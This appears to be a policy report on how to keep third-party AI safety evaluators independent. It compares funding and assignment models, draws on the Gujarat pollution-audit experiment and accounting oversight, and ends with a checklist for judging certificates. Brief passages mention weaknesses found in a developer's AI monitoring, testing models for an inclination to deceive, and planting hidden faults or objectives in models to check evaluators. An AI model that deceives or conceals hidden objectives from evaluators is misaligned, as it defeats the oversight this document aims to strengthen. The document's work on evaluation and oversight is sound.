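Evaluators under these pressures have still published findings that developers would not have liked. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that argument. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR the best access of any of its evaluators. OpenAI also engaged METR again after METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. These cases suggest that developers do not always punish criticism, though nobody knows how many criticisms evaluators withheld.

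Protecting its reputation gives an evaluator one reason to be honest, because donors and developers have little use for a nonprofit whose reports nobody believes. But Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had built its reputation over nearly 90 years and lost it only after Enron's investors had lost their money. Reputation encourages honesty best when errors are discovered quickly. If a model has a rare dangerous flaw, years may pass before anyone learns that an evaluator missed it, and by then the people who tested the model may work elsewhere.

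Philanthropic funding removes the most direct financial pressure. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it accepted no payment for the Hugging Face investigation. But that investigation depended on free computing power from OpenAI, so the company still controlled something METR needed.

Donors can have interests of their own. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He didn't cite a biased finding, and METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is some evidence of its independence. Still, a donor may own shares in a developer. Others may give money because they believe AI is very dangerous, which could bias an evaluator toward reporting dangers too quickly.

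An evaluator that declines payment from a developer can still have a conflict of interest if its staff receive job offers from the developer or own shares in it, or if the developer has the right to approve the report. Not every evaluator can afford to decline payment, since only a few have donors as generous as METR's. A developer that gives up its right to approve one report can still choose who writes the next one.

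## Ways to choose, pay and supervise evaluators

A two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides the best evidence that evaluators become more honest when the companies they assess stop choosing and paying them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

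### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid the firm itself. The system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI evaluators. The regulator certified audit teams and recertified them every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing a false report.

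The audits were unreliable anyway. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were presumably skipping some measurements. In one comparison, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. When independent engineers measured the same plants, 59% of their readings were over the limit.

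The study covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

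Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. The plants also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This is encouraging for AI, which has too few evaluators to replace the existing ones with more scrupulous people.

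The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because every plant under that system got all the parts. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat checks, a well-paid auditor could still take money from the plant. Repeat checks alone would be a weak deterrent if plants could keep hiring the most lenient auditor. Randomly assigning auditors would fail if the fee didn't cover the work. The researchers also have some evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped, though it doesn't come from the experiment's randomization. A legislator who copied only the central fund would have no good reason to expect an 80% improvement.

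False reporting continued even under the full package. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14% there.

Checking AI evaluators would be harder because two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is inclined to deceive people, whereas an engineer can measure the same chimney again with the same kind of instrument. Gujarat's regulator also acted on bad results, and had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten in the year before the study. American AI developers face no comparable penalty for a bad assessment today.

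### Who pays and who chooses

Reforms like Gujarat's are rare. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay AI auditors but recommend none of them yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

**The developer pays and chooses.** This is the usual arrangement when an evaluator charges for its work, and the FRONTIER Act would keep it while requiring evaluators to hold a government licence. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill partly because he expects a market to attract engineers from AI companies and veterans of the insurance industry. Evaluators would compete on their records, and the government could revoke the licence of any that did biased or shoddy work.

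King adds that no developer wants an evaluator known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. This preference also weakens his argument, because Gujarat's plants wanted cheap, quick audits too, and competition pushed the price below the cost of doing the work. Those auditors also risked losing their certification. The threat of losing a licence would deter AI evaluators only if someone regularly checked their work.

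*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes paying evaluators from a compulsory pooled fund. Developers would pay fees into the fund based on the amount and complexity of the assessment they need. An administrator independent of both developers and evaluators would select the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, whatever the evaluator found. Evaluators would bid by submitting a test plan, and the administrator would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

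The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, because repeat tests are easy to cut when money is short. Neither the developers nor the original evaluator could block spending from the reserve.

The levy could be small. The one-team scenario for five developers would cost about $68 million a year in staff and computing. A "very large" developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, so five of them together would have spent an average of at least $16.7 billion a year. A levy of about 0.4% of that spending would cover the scenario's cost.

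A voluntary fund would be easier to start, but developers could also abandon it more easily. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, but the forum's members are the developers themselves. Meta set up a voluntary fund for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It put $130 million into a trust that it could not revoke, enough for six years, but the board depends on Meta to top it up.

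**A public body assigns the evaluator.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each job. This is the American proposal closest to Gujarat's random assignment. However, paying the fees would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked its auditor might leave. Congress could fix this by making participation compulsory for the largest developers.

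An official who assigns evaluators could show political favouritism by giving a friendly company a mild evaluator and its rival a harsh one. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. Drawing evaluators by lot from a published list would make favouritism harder, but would help little if only two or three organisations are qualified in a subject.

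Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, can order a firm to undergo a review by a "skilled person". Either the authority or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays. An AI regulator with a similar power could order a review after an incident without having to assign an evaluator to every routine assessment.

**The government does the testing.** Taxpayers fund the work and officials choose what to test. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would have the National Security Agency do the testing, because its staff can handle secrets that most private evaluators can't see. Government testers don't need a developer's repeat business, but they may face political pressure, and agencies struggle to match the industry's pay. Public testing also isn't automatically better than private testing. Gujarat introduced private audits because people thought the state's own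 inspections had failed.

**Insurers pay.** An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so Brundage and colleagues think it would want an accurate assessment. This argument works best for ordinary losses. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for research into the larger one. Insurers have been asking regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies, which suggests many would rather not cover them.

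METR can refuse developers' money because philanthropic donors fund it, but not everyone trusts the donors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 organisations, because many of its members have ties to AI companies through billionaires, their foundations and former industry staff. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These ties are worth disclosing, but they don't show that any particular report was biased.

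Who pays an evaluator matters less if the payer can't withdraw the money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) studied who controlled the resources in 12 African evaluation projects. It classes a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as the grant lasts, but free computing credits from a provider as only partly under its control. By this measure, METR's salaries are more secure than the computing it received from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation.

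| Arrangement | Who pays and who chooses | Conflict it removes | Conflict it adds | Speed and expertise | Supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer does both | None | The evaluator wants repeat business | Fast; the developer can pick the best specialist, or the mildest | King; the FRONTIER Act as introduced |
| Pooled fund | Developers pay; an administrator chooses | One developer can't cut off an evaluator's pay | The evaluator must please the administrator, and developers may lobby for low fees | Slower, but can pay specialists market rates | Kalkar and colleagues; Anthropic backs pooled payment |
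| State assignment | Developers pay; a public body chooses | Developers can't shop for a lenient evaluator | Political favouritism | Slower; limited by the number of qualified evaluators | Federation of American Scientists |
| Government testing | Taxpayers pay; an agency chooses | No commercial dependence | Political pressure on findings | Good access to secrets; slow hiring | Gottheimer and Lawler |
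| Insurance | The insurer does both | The payer wants an accurate answer | Little concern for losses above the policy limit | Depends on insurers that will cover AI | Brundage and colleagues consider it promising |
| Philanthropy | Donors pay; the developer still controls access | No dependence on fees | Donors' shares and beliefs | Can act quickly; money may run out | METR, for its own work |

For the largest developers, a compulsory levy with neutral assignment looks like the best option, because it copies more of the Gujarat system than the other options do. The main practical objection is delay, since an administrator that invited bids for every monthly update would still be choosing an evaluator when the next update arrived. The administrator could instead assign each developer an evaluator for a fixed term of two or three years. The developer could dismiss the evaluator during that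 term only by proving a conflict of interest or serious misconduct. The evaluator would have time to learn the company's systems, and the administrator would rotate it before it became too close to the company.

Paying evaluators through a neutral party doesn't guarantee them access. A developer could still answer questions slowly or restrict what its staff may say, so the law would also have to require cooperation.

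### Limits on income from one client

An evaluator can afford to lose a client that provides only a small part of its income. The international ethics code for accountants therefore requires extra safeguards if an audit firm earns more than 15% of its fees from one listed company for two years in a row.

AI has too few large developers to copy this rule directly. If an evaluator has *k* clients and no other income, its largest client must provide at least 1/*k* of the total. To keep every client at or below a cap *c*, it needs

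*k* ≥ 1/*c*.

If an evaluator may earn no more than 15% of its income from any one client, it needs at least seven clients, even if they all pay the same amount. A 10% cap requires at least ten. An evaluator with only five or six frontier developers as clients can't meet either cap, because its largest client provides at least 20% of its income when there are five and at least about 17% when there are six.

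Evaluators could meet the caps by also earning income from grants, government contracts or work for companies that use AI but don't develop it. If *k* developers pay equal fees and each may provide at most a fraction *c* of an evaluator's income, the evaluator needs at least a fraction 1 − *kc* from other sources.

| Developers served | Smallest possible share from the largest client, with no other income | Other income needed for a 15% cap | Other income needed for a 10% cap |
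|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 90% |
| 3 | 33% | 55% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| 7 | 14% | None | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | None | None |

A large nonprofit that serves five developers could probably find a quarter of its income elsewhere, but a small specialist embedded in one company would find it much harder to raise 85%. Developers have also discussed barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Under such a rule, an evaluator could meet a strict income cap only if most of its money came from outside the company where it works.

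A reasonable compromise would be to publish each developer's share of an evaluator's income now, phase in a cap on that share as the market grows, and average the share over three years so that one large contract does not breach the cap. The cap would matter much less with a pooled fund, because no single developer could cut off the evaluator's pay.

### Former employees, job offers and shares

Bans on recent employees and shareholders also shrink the pool of evaluators, especially if they cover a developer's competitors. Suppose 100 people are qualified to assess frontier models. In the past two years, 30 of them worked for one of five developers, six at each, and another 15 own shares in one of the five, three in each. A ban covering only the developer being assessed would exclude nine people, while a ban covering all five would exclude 45.

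If a rule bars people only from assessing a developer they have a tie to, each developer loses nine possible assessors and has 91 left. If the rule bars people with a tie to any of the five developers from all assessments, only 55 assessors remain. Dividing them evenly among four risk areas gives about 14 per area, roughly half of what the one-team scenario needs.

The broader rule has merit because someone who owns shares in Anthropic may gain if OpenAI gets a bad report. American heart specialists face the same problem when they write treatment guidelines, since a panel member may have ties to a company whose drug competes with the one under discussion. Their two main professional bodies let such a member join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

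AI evaluators could adopt a similar compromise. A person who recently left a developer could explain how its systems work and suggest tests, but someone else would grade the results and sign the finding. People who own shares in the assessed company, or whose close family do, should take no part in the assessment. Kalkar and colleagues recommend recusal in both cases. They also say evaluators should not sell the companies they assess advice on fixing problems.

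Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving from developers to evaluators and for those moving the other way. Rules for moves to developers are harder to get right. If evaluators' staff could not join a developer for two years after assessing it, fewer talented people would take the job. The hope of joining a developer can also improve people's work, as the hope of a similar move did for credit analysts. A shorter wait that applied only to the company a person had assessed would probably reduce both drawbacks and prevent most of the harm. In any case, evaluators should remove someone from an assessment as soon as that person begins job talks with the developer.

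Requiring evaluators to disclose competing interests shrinks the pool of eligible evaluators less than other conflict-of-interest rules do, so disclosure rules can be broad. The scientific journal *PNAS*, for example, asks authors to disclose competing interests from the previous 48 months.

### AEF-1 and the open letter

While governments decide on rules, evaluators have written some of their own. The main set, AEF-1, gives minimum conditions for independent evaluations and was produced by the AI Evaluator Forum in 2025. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, Transluce, SecureBio, RAND and AVERI among the forum's founding members, and notes that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of AEF-1.

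Under AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators must at least be able to send the model open-ended queries, and should ideally have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. A checklist shows readers which conditions an evaluation met.

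The standard's conflict-of-interest rules have gaps. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the checklist covers staff employment by the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not jobs that ended last month, recent consulting or pending job offers. In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment.

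Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR evidently told readers more than the question required. AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which arguably covers job talks. The checklist still needs a more specific question, because a less careful evaluator could answer the existing one truthfully and leave readers with the wrong impression.

He also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. AEF-1 bans control by the assessed developer, but that ban would not apply if OpenAI controlled an organisation that assessed Anthropic. The evaluator would only have to disclose any shares that OpenAI held in it. Extending the ban to competitors would be easy and would exclude hardly anyone.

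The forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is stricter in several ways. Its signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluators, and their number has since passed 200. Besides rejecting other significant business with developers, they call for:

- several evaluation organisations at each developer, covering different risks and free to publish their disagreements
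- direct communication with the company's board
- public findings, with time-limited redactions for a few stated reasons such as security and privacy
- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments

Evaluators stand to gain from better access and more secure funding, so their support is partly self-interested, but the conditions are sensible. The demand for continued funding goes further than most current arrangements. The letter's one large omission is that the developer would still choose its evaluators, and could replace a critical one with another that met every condition.

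### Accreditation, repeat checks and signatures

Accreditation keeps out evaluators who lack the skills for the work, but it protects less well against skilled evaluators who have a reason not to do it properly, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. Kalkar and colleagues recommend approving evaluators for particular kinds of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess classroom tutors would not automatically be approved to assess hacking. They also note that nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions to accredit AI evaluators.

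A good accreditor would test evaluators as well as read their procedures. Kalkar and colleagues suggest slipping test cases into ordinary work, so that evaluators don't know when someone is checking them. An AI accreditor could plant a hidden fault in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it. Anthropic's exercise with a hidden objective showed that researchers can build such a test, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

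Planted faults would also make it possible to pay evaluators bonuses for accuracy, because the accreditor would know the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues rightly oppose paying evaluators more for finding more failures, which would encourage false alarms.

Repeat checks by a second team would copy the Gujarat system most directly. Repeating a random 20% of the work in the one-team scenario would take about 21 more people, compared with 104 to repeat everything. An evaluator that completed eight assessments a year would have an 83% chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8⁸). The supervisor should choose which assessments to repeat only after the first team has submitted its report, and the developer would have to keep the assessed version of the model available.

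The two teams may disagree because they used different prompts or because one was luckier, so a disagreement does not necessarily mean the first team was careless. A third team or a panel should review the evidence before anyone loses accreditation. Otherwise, evaluators would learn to copy one another's methods.

Personal signatures make it harder for an assessor to blame the organisation. Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts with public reputations are harder to pressure than anonymous ones, though the company sells the services of such experts. Evidence from accounting is mixed. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Audit Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) found signs of better audits, as well as higher fees, after Britain made audit partners sign in their own names. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) found little effect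 from an American rule that companies' audit partners be named publicly. Signatures cost almost nothing, so evaluators should use them, but they won't replace repeat checks.

### Supervising the supervisors of AI

After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. Listed companies and brokers must pay fees to fund the board, but each company still chooses and pays its own auditor. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require this.

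The PCAOB therefore offers some evidence on what supervision can achieve when clients still pay their auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors were in countries that let the board's inspectors in with those whose auditors were in countries that kept them out. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The study suggests that the prospect of inspection improves audits, although it was not a randomised experiment and countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways.

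Supervision also reduced the number of auditors. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the reforms, and that they had generally done worse work than the firms that stayed. Accounting had enough firms to withstand that loss, but AI evaluation has only a few dozen organisations. A supervisor should therefore first set deadlines for correcting problems, and expel evaluators only for serious or repeated failures.

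Two decades of inspections have not made audits reliably good. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though the rate for all audits is probably lower because inspectors pick many risky ones. Some auditors have also cheated. Staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect, with help from former board employees. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A supervisor of AI safety evaluators would need a waiting period before its staff could join the evaluators it inspects, and would have to keep secret which cases it plans to inspect.

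Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both want a similar body for AI. The body in Kalkar et al.'s design would review a mix of randomly chosen assessments, high-stakes ones and those that drew credible complaints. It would accept each assessment, require corrections or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator whose evidence did not support its conclusions would have to redo the work at its own expense, and serious failures would bar it from new assignments.

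Reviewing files takes much less work than repeating tests. If the body reviewed a quarter of the work in the one-team scenario, and each review took a tenth of the original effort, it would need fewer than three full-time reviewers, plus managers and lawyers. But a reviewer who reads only the file can't find a fault that the evaluator never recorded, so a serious scheme needs repeat tests as well as reviews.

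### Judging whether a certificate is independent

A certificate from an independent evaluator can still be useless if the evaluation is too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It therefore helps to check what a certificate covers before asking who issued it.

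Few certificates issued in the next few years will have favourable answers to every question below. The first two questions deserve the most weight, because an evaluator that the developer can replace or stop paying has a reason to be lenient, even if it does well on the others. If the certificate and its supporting documents don't answer a question, the reader should assume the less favourable answer.

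| Question | Answer that supports trust |
|---|---|
| Who chose the evaluator? | A body that the developer does not control, preferably by lot |
| Can the developer end the payment or access after a bad report? | No; both last for a fixed term |
| How much of the evaluator's income comes from this developer? | A published share, ideally below 15% |
| Does the evaluator do other business with the developer or its competitors? | None of significance, and the evaluator lists the rest |
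| Do the assessors or their close families own shares in the developer? | No |
| Have the assessors recently worked for the developer or discussed a job there? | No, or they took no part in the finding |
| Who decided what to test? | The evaluator, which could widen the scope when it found something |
| Who controlled the final text? | The evaluator; it marks every redaction and gives the reason |
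| Who signed the finding? | Named people who did or directly supervised the work |
| Could another team repeat the assessment? | Yes, and a supervisor repeats a random sample |
| Who can punish the evaluator for poor work? | An accreditor or regulator that inspects its files and can suspend it |
| Has the evaluator ever refused a certificate or reported that the evidence was insufficient? | Yes, in public |
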